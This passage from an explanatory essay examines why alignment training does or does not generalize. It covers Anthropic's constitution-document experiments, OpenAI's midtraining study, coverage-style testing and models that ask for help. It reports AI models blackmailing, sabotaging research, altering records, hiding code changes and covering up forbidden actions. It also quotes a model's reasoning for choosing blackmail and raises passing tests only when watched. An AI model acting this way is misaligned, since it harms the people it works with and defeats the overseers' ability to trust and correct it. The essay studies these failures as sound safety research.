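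But part of the advantage came from better answers. Claude had reviewed and rewritten each piece of advice to fit the relevant section of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that last rewrite, the misconduct rate after training on advice was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

The released models show a similar pattern. Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like dilemmas, misbehaves much more often than Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models in situations very different from those dilemmas. But the models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

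### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved because its alignment training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. In their view, when the model was acting alone with an email account, it did what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do, and much of that text was science fiction. In the research-sabotage dilemma, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

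They therefore tried to change those expectations. They trained a base model on artificial documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well, none of them aimed at the dilemmas in the test. Training on a large collection of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The documents took many forms, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and some were critical of the constitution. The model learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same information written as questions and answers.

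The gains also lasted through further training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small model, three of them trained on the documents, then trained all four with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead. This doesn't show that the gains would survive training that rewards misconduct, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

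### Principles or a better kind of coverage?

Anthropic concludes that teaching principles can work better than showing good behaviour alone, and that doing both seems to work best. But the experiments don't show that principles can replace coverage. The larger set of test-like dilemmas apparently also contained ethical reasoning, but didn't improve the audit results. Advice without carefully rewritten answers didn't help much either. The successful training set had both good reasons and situations unlike the test.

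The training data was also systematically broad. A program divided the constitution into principles, generated several types of situation for each, and wrote scenarios of each type. In effect, the developers still relied on coverage, but of a list of principles rather than a list of temptations, and someone still had to write that list. No experiment trained a model on equally good advice about a narrow range of situations, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from breadth.

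Another experiment supports the proposal to vary contexts. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary conversations with harmful requests and added tool descriptions and more varied instructions. They left the requests unchanged, and the tools were never useful. Yet in reinforcement learning, models that practised on a mixture including these conversations improved slightly but significantly faster on the three dilemmas. The models may have learned that having tools doesn't change what counts as harmful.

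Stories about AI may not always work as well as they did for Anthropic. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes three versions of a model similar in size to o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well, another on the same number about AIs that chose badly, and the third on neither. All three then had further training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning.

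On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions ranked as expected. On most tests of realistic conversation, the two versions trained on documents did about equally well, and at least as well as the third. In one test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good ones. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

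OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may have made the subject of alignment more prominent in the model. OpenAI also deliberately left safety training out of its experiment, whereas Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. Documents may help mainly when later training builds on them. Anthropic's documents also described a whole constitution, while OpenAI's described AIs in particular scenarios.

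Training aimed at a test can produce improvements that extend beyond it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for ways to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents optimised for several benchmarks at once, which may have made a narrow fix less likely to score best. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

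New kinds of misconduct have kept appearing. In July 2026, after the progress on blackmail, Anthropic described agents in simulated workplaces that altered records, hid a change to code, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person acting on their behalf. That December, Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, also mentioned attacks by Claude and other AI systems on real people's computers, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. He judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

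This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that advice transferred better than practice on dilemmas, because a method can beat a poor alternative and still leave a model's behaviour unchanged in many situations. Lindsey's judgement is a good reason to doubt that a model with a low score on three dilemmas, or even on a broad audit, will behave well elsewhere.

### A map of temptations

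If training has to be broad, developers need to know where it is still thin. An engineer who spent years introducing coverage-driven verification to driverless-car companies proposes using it here. The dimensions would include the temptation, the model's role, what it knows and how much harm it could do. He illustrates the tally of tests with invented numbers:

| Temptation | Model's role | Planned tests completed | Failures |
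|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Chief executive | 23% | 0.5% |
| Self-preservation | Assistant | 100% | 1.1% |
| Reputation | Researcher | 95% | 5.2% |

The researcher's failures are a reason for more training on that kind of case. The chief executive has the lowest failure rate, but that rate may come from very few tests. If there was one failure in 200 trials, the observed rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could be nearly 3%.

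The engineer is confident about the method for cars but describes his case for alignment as an argument by analogy. He is least sure about long tasks. A good chief executive withholds some information, manages other people's impressions and times announcements carefully, so doing the job well comes close to misconduct. Reinforcement learning over months of simulated business would reward the model for behaving this way, and sometimes for actual misconduct. In one simulation of a year in business, competing models formed price cartels.

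Long tasks are also hard to cover because each decision changes the situations that follow, and a longer story has more features that might matter. The engineer calls this perhaps the hardest problem and leaves it unsolved. The cost alone could be prohibitive. By the rule of three, showing that a model fails in fewer than one in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If each run simulates one year and costs $100, testing a single combination of conditions would cost $300,000.

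He also warns that failure rates become uninformative if a model is deliberately trying to pass the tests. Random variation may make tests harder to recognise, but a capable model that behaves well whenever it might be watched could still pass them all. The method is better suited to a model whose aims are mostly good but which fails under unusual pressure.

### Stopping to ask

A model might not need practice at every difficult decision if it could recognise unfamiliar ones and leave them to a person. Suppose a robot has learned to make coffee on empty surfaces, and then finds a vase in its way. Even a better learner could not tell from the same training data whether breaking the vase would be bad, harmless or desirable, but a robot that noticed the vase was new could ask.

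In theory this can work very well. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025) is part of a project that produced an algorithm and a proof that, over time, the algorithm's performance approaches that of the mentor it consults and the share of decisions on which it asks for help falls to zero.

Detecting unfamiliar cases is harder in practice. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to reach a coin, which during training is always by the right-hand wall. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent may run to the wall anyway. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh et al., 2024) gave such agents the option of asking for help. Sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar cases did worse than a simple rule to ask for help after a long time on an unfinished level. The objects on the screen were familiar, and only their arrangement was new. The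 blackmail dilemma also consists of familiar things, such as office emails, an affair and a planned shutdown.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases would miss many mistakes, because the model also gets some familiar cases wrong. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 decisions are unfamiliar, and the model gets 10% of those and 1% of the rest wrong. The detector sends all 50 to a person, although the model would have handled 45 of them correctly. It prevents 5 mistakes and misses 9 or 10 among the familiar cases.

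A more useful signal would predict mistakes directly. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Khanh and Trinh, 2025) reports such a signal in the probabilities that chat models give to their answers to multiple-choice questions. Training after pretraining makes these probabilities unreliable as estimates of how often the model is right, but answers with higher probabilities still tend to be correct more often. However, these questions have agreed answers, and a model can be just as confident about a harmful action as about a harmless one.

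Another approach is to have the model consider the possible harm, whether or not the case is new. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, told language-model agents that they could quit a task, and should if they couldn't rule out bad consequences. Average safety rose by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Quitting is not always safe. A car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger, so engineers have to decide which action is cautious for each use.

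A model can also recognise a doubtful case and go ahead anyway. Kutasov and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of a model that chose blackmail. It wrote that using the affair as leverage was ethically grey and might count as blackmail, but that its assigned goal mattered more. In the same scenario, a model trained on advice considered five options and accepted the shutdown. Better detection of doubtful cases would not have helped the first model, because it had already noticed the problem. It needed a habit of caution that carried over from its training to a situation it had never practised.
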